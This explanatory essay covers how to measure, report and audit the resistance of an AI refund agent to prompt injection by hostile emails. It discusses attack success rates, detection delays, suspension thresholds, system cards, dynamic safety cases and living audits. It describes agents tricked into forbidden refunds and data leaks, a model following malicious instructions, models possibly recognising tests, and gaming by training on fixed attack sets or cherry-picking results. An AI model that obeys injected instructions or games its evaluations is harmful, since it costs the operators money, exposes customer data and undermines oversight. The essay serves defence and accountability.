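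Testers eventually have to replace a fixed set. OpenAI did so after its model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 newer flaws. When the refund shop replaces its fixed set, it should run both sets for one quarter so that it can tell whether a change in the result comes from the new questions.

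Anthropic partly solves this problem by retesting older models. In September it replaced its tests on influence operations and began to count partial help with a harmful request as a failure. It warns that older models' scores can differ from those in earlier cards because it updates its tests. Readers can therefore compare models within one card, but scores from different cards may not be comparable.

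### What happened after an attack worked

The number of successful attacks can fall while the damage grows, for instance if five data leaks replace 20 false promises. The refund shop therefore reports severity separately. In the second quarter, successful attacks increased at all three severity levels, and the four data leaks were a new kind of problem.

To measure detection, the shop added the simulated payments to the list its fraud staff normally check. In the first quarter, staff noticed 7 of 11 forbidden payments within 14 days. In the second, they noticed 19 of 49 over the same period, and the median delay for those 19 was three days. Reporting only that median would make detection look faster than in the first quarter, although staff missed 30 payments. Because staff noticed fewer than half of the 49, the median delay for all of them is longer than 14 days.

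These figures also help to interpret real incidents. If staff notice real fraud as often as simulated fraud, there were probably about three wrongful refunds in the first quarter, when staff found two, and about eight in the second, when they found three. The counts are too small for more than a rough estimate, but finding three incidents is weak evidence that only three occurred.

A report should measure the time to repair up to the point where the repair works, even if the ticket was closed earlier. In the second quarter, the shop needed nine days to change its filter and ten more for a new test. After adapting to the new filter, the same attacker succeeded on the first attempt in 15 of 300 cases, or 5.0% (3.1–8.1%), with no data leaks. The repair also reduced the number of genuine emails the agent handled correctly by eight, to 481 of 500.

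The shop set its suspension threshold before the first test. The agent must get human approval to pay refunds if the upper end of the interval for first attempts exceeds 10%, or if any high-severity attack succeeds. The agent failed both criteria in the second quarter and passed after it was repaired.

Using the upper end of the interval stops the shop from avoiding suspension by testing less. Two successes in 20 attempts would be a rate of 10%, but the interval would reach 30%. Even with no successes in 20 attempts, the upper end would be about 16%, so the shop would have to test more before the agent could pay refunds on its own.

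If the developer doesn't state a threshold in advance, it can justify almost any result as acceptable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises this problem with Anthropic's biological risk tests. The new model did somewhat better than earlier ones, and Anthropic decided it had not reached the next risk level. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it.

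### What system cards already disclose

Some system cards already contain several of these fields. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 breaks down attack success by product type, number of attempts and safeguards, and the company's September cards give intervals for many results. The card for Opus 5.5 says Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. It also reports that the model resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5 in every test shown, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

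Other statements are harder to use. For example, OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" against prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol gives the direction of the change but not its size.

A system card mainly describes tests run before release, so it can't include later incidents or repairs. The refund shop needs its own report to cover those, as well as its own tools and instructions.

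### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A list of results doesn't explain why the shop considers its agent safe enough. For this, engineers in aviation and nuclear power use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The shop might claim that hostile emails will cost it less than €1,000 a month. Its argument would combine the refund limit, the expected number of attacks and their success rate. Its evidence would include test results and payment records.

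Traditional safety cases change little between design changes. Lee and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit AI, partly because an outside company can update the model and the operator has no control over the update. In a dynamic safety case, new evidence changes the confidence in each claim while the system is in use. If the success rate of attacks on a shop's agent quadruples, the shop has to recalculate its expected losses and may have to withdraw any claim that depends on them.

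*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to calculate such changes. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 100%. In its standard form, with *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). For the claim that the agent will resist the next attack, the first quarter's 291 failed attacks and 9 successful ones give 96.4% belief, 3.0% disbelief and 0.7% uncertainty. With only 29 failed attacks and one successful one, uncertainty would be 6.3%, which shows that the smaller test provides weaker evidence.

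Pooling results over time can understate the current risk when attackers improve. Across both quarters, 45 of 600 first attempts succeeded, a rate of 7.5% with an interval of 5.7% to 9.9%. The upper end is just below the shop's 10% threshold, even though the current attacker succeeds 12% of the time. A dynamic safety case should therefore discard or discount results from an outdated attacker.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of a series, comes close to a dynamic safety case for the company's most serious risks. Its section on misalignment argues from numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This structure makes it easier to see which conclusion a new finding affects. The refund shop would need only a few claims,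 about payments, customer data and the number of hostile emails.

### Audits that expire when something changes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify the safety claims of the most advanced AI developers through "living assessments, not stale PDFs". Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year, with additional reviews after new releases and serious incidents. Automated monitoring would continuously check what changes quickly, such as a model's behaviour through the API.

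Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, including the model version and safeguards. A material change would automatically downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what counts as a material change for AI.

The refund shop's certificate needs a condition about attackers as well as one about the configuration, for example that no renewed campaign has exceeded the suspension threshold in the last three months. Nothing in the agent changed between February and May, so under the configuration condition alone, the first-quarter certificate would have stayed valid while the attack success rate quadrupled.

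Under the proposal, auditors would also state how far they relied on the company's own information, using four levels of assurance. The lowest level reflects the best current practice, and the highest two aren't yet feasible. The refund shop should at least state who ran the attacks, who checked the results and who paid. Two of the paper's many contributors work for AIUC, though the proposal would limit auditors' conflicts of interest.

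Levy and Berger's framework suits ordinary companies better. Staff register an agent with its owner, task, importance and what it depends on. The company uses this information to write a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions that software can check. For a document-reading agent, the conditions include that its sources are reachable, its tools return the expected fields and it still has a valid owner. Each check produces a record with the failed condition, the strength of the evidence, the severity and a recommended repair.

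The framework focuses on breakdowns rather than attacks, so the refund shop would have to add its own attack success rates. The evidence for the framework is also thin. The prototype gave the expected answer in all six scenarios, but Levy and Berger wrote the scenarios themselves and didn't measure how many real failures it would miss. The prototype is itself built on a language model, so a model update could make it less reliable too.

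### Who should see which fields

Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board, senior managers and in some cases regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair. The refund shop could divide its own report in a similar way:

| Recipient | What they should receive |
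|---|---|
| Public | Model and main safeguards, test dates, tasks, attack success rates with intervals, number of incidents, suspension threshold and whether the agent reached it |
| Business customers | Also the full configuration, attacker's access and budget, results by severity, detection and repair times, and tests not completed |
| Auditor | Everything, including the attack texts and logs, with enough access to repeat a sample of the tests |
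| Regulator | The customer version and the auditor's findings, prompt notice of serious incidents, and the rest on request |

Business customers, such as a brand whose orders the shop handles, need more detail than the public because they may have to decide whether to keep sending personal data to the agent. The shop should also tell them about a suspension the same day instead of waiting for the quarterly report.

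The list of incomplete tests is useful to customers, but fraudsters could also use it to learn that nobody has tested the transcript feature, so it doesn't belong in the public version. A company could abuse the same argument to hide embarrassing results, so the auditor should decide whether each omission is justified.

### Attackers, targets, costs and ignored alerts

**Publishing results could help attackers.** Fraudsters who see a 12% success rate would learn that the shop is worth attacking, but they could easily find this out by sending a few emails. The text of a working attack would save them much more effort, so the shop can keep the texts secret. It can also delay publishing the figures until it has repaired the weakness, but it should set a deadline, perhaps 90 days after the test, so that the figures don't stay secret indefinitely if the repair is never finished.

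Brundage and colleagues warn that a published number can become a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The refund shop could reach an attack success rate of zero by having its agent pass every email to a person, which is why the report includes genuine emails. It could also train the agent on the fixed set of attacks. The success rate would then fall for old attacks but stay high for renewed ones, and a reader who saw both rates could notice the difference.

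The shop could also repeat the campaign and publish only the best result. An agent with a true attack success rate of 5% would score 3% or less in about 6.5% of campaigns with 300 attempts. With three campaigns, the chance that the best result is 3% or less rises to 18%. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors fix their questions, measures and success criteria in advance. They also want companies to promise not to view private test material or train on it without the auditor's consent.

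Small firms may not be able to pay for continuous testing, although the computing costs are modest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If the agent and the attacker together use 10,000 input and 1,500 output tokens per attempt, each attempt costs $0.14. The shop's 3,300 attempts, including the fixed set, would cost at most $462 a quarter.

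Specialists cost much more. Four days at €1,500 a day would come to €6,000. If 20 shops use the same supplier's agent, they could share the renewed attacks for €300 each and run the fixed set on their own configurations for $42. They would still have to test any tool that only one of them uses. A shop could also run fewer attacks and accept a wider interval. Three successes in 100 attempts give the same 3% rate as nine in 300, but the upper end of the interval rises from 5.6% to 8.5%.

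Independent testers may be hard to find at any price. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but independent assessors are a relatively small part of it. There is also little evidence about which tests are worth their cost. In *The times, they are a-changing*, Liles (2026) introduces a proposal by Cisco's security group Talos for continuous independent testing of security products, and notes that research still has to establish what works and what it costs to sustain. For now, a shop with a €100 refund limit can reasonably test less than a bank.

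A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate produces about 18 false alarms a year, and staff may soon stop reading the alerts. The shop could repeat the test after each alarm and notify staff only if the second result is also bad. If the two results are independent, this leaves about one false alarm a year. But a test that catches a real change 80% of the time would then catch it only 64% of the time on a given day, so the shop should alert staff to severe failures without waiting for a second test.

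Each alert also needs a named person who has to respond, and a consequence if nobody does. Levy and Berger suggest reporting failures in important agents to an administrator and, where necessary, restricting the agent's use until it is ready again. The refund shop can build the consequence into its payment system. When the agent reaches the suspension threshold, the system requires human approval for every refund, whether or not anyone has read the alert.
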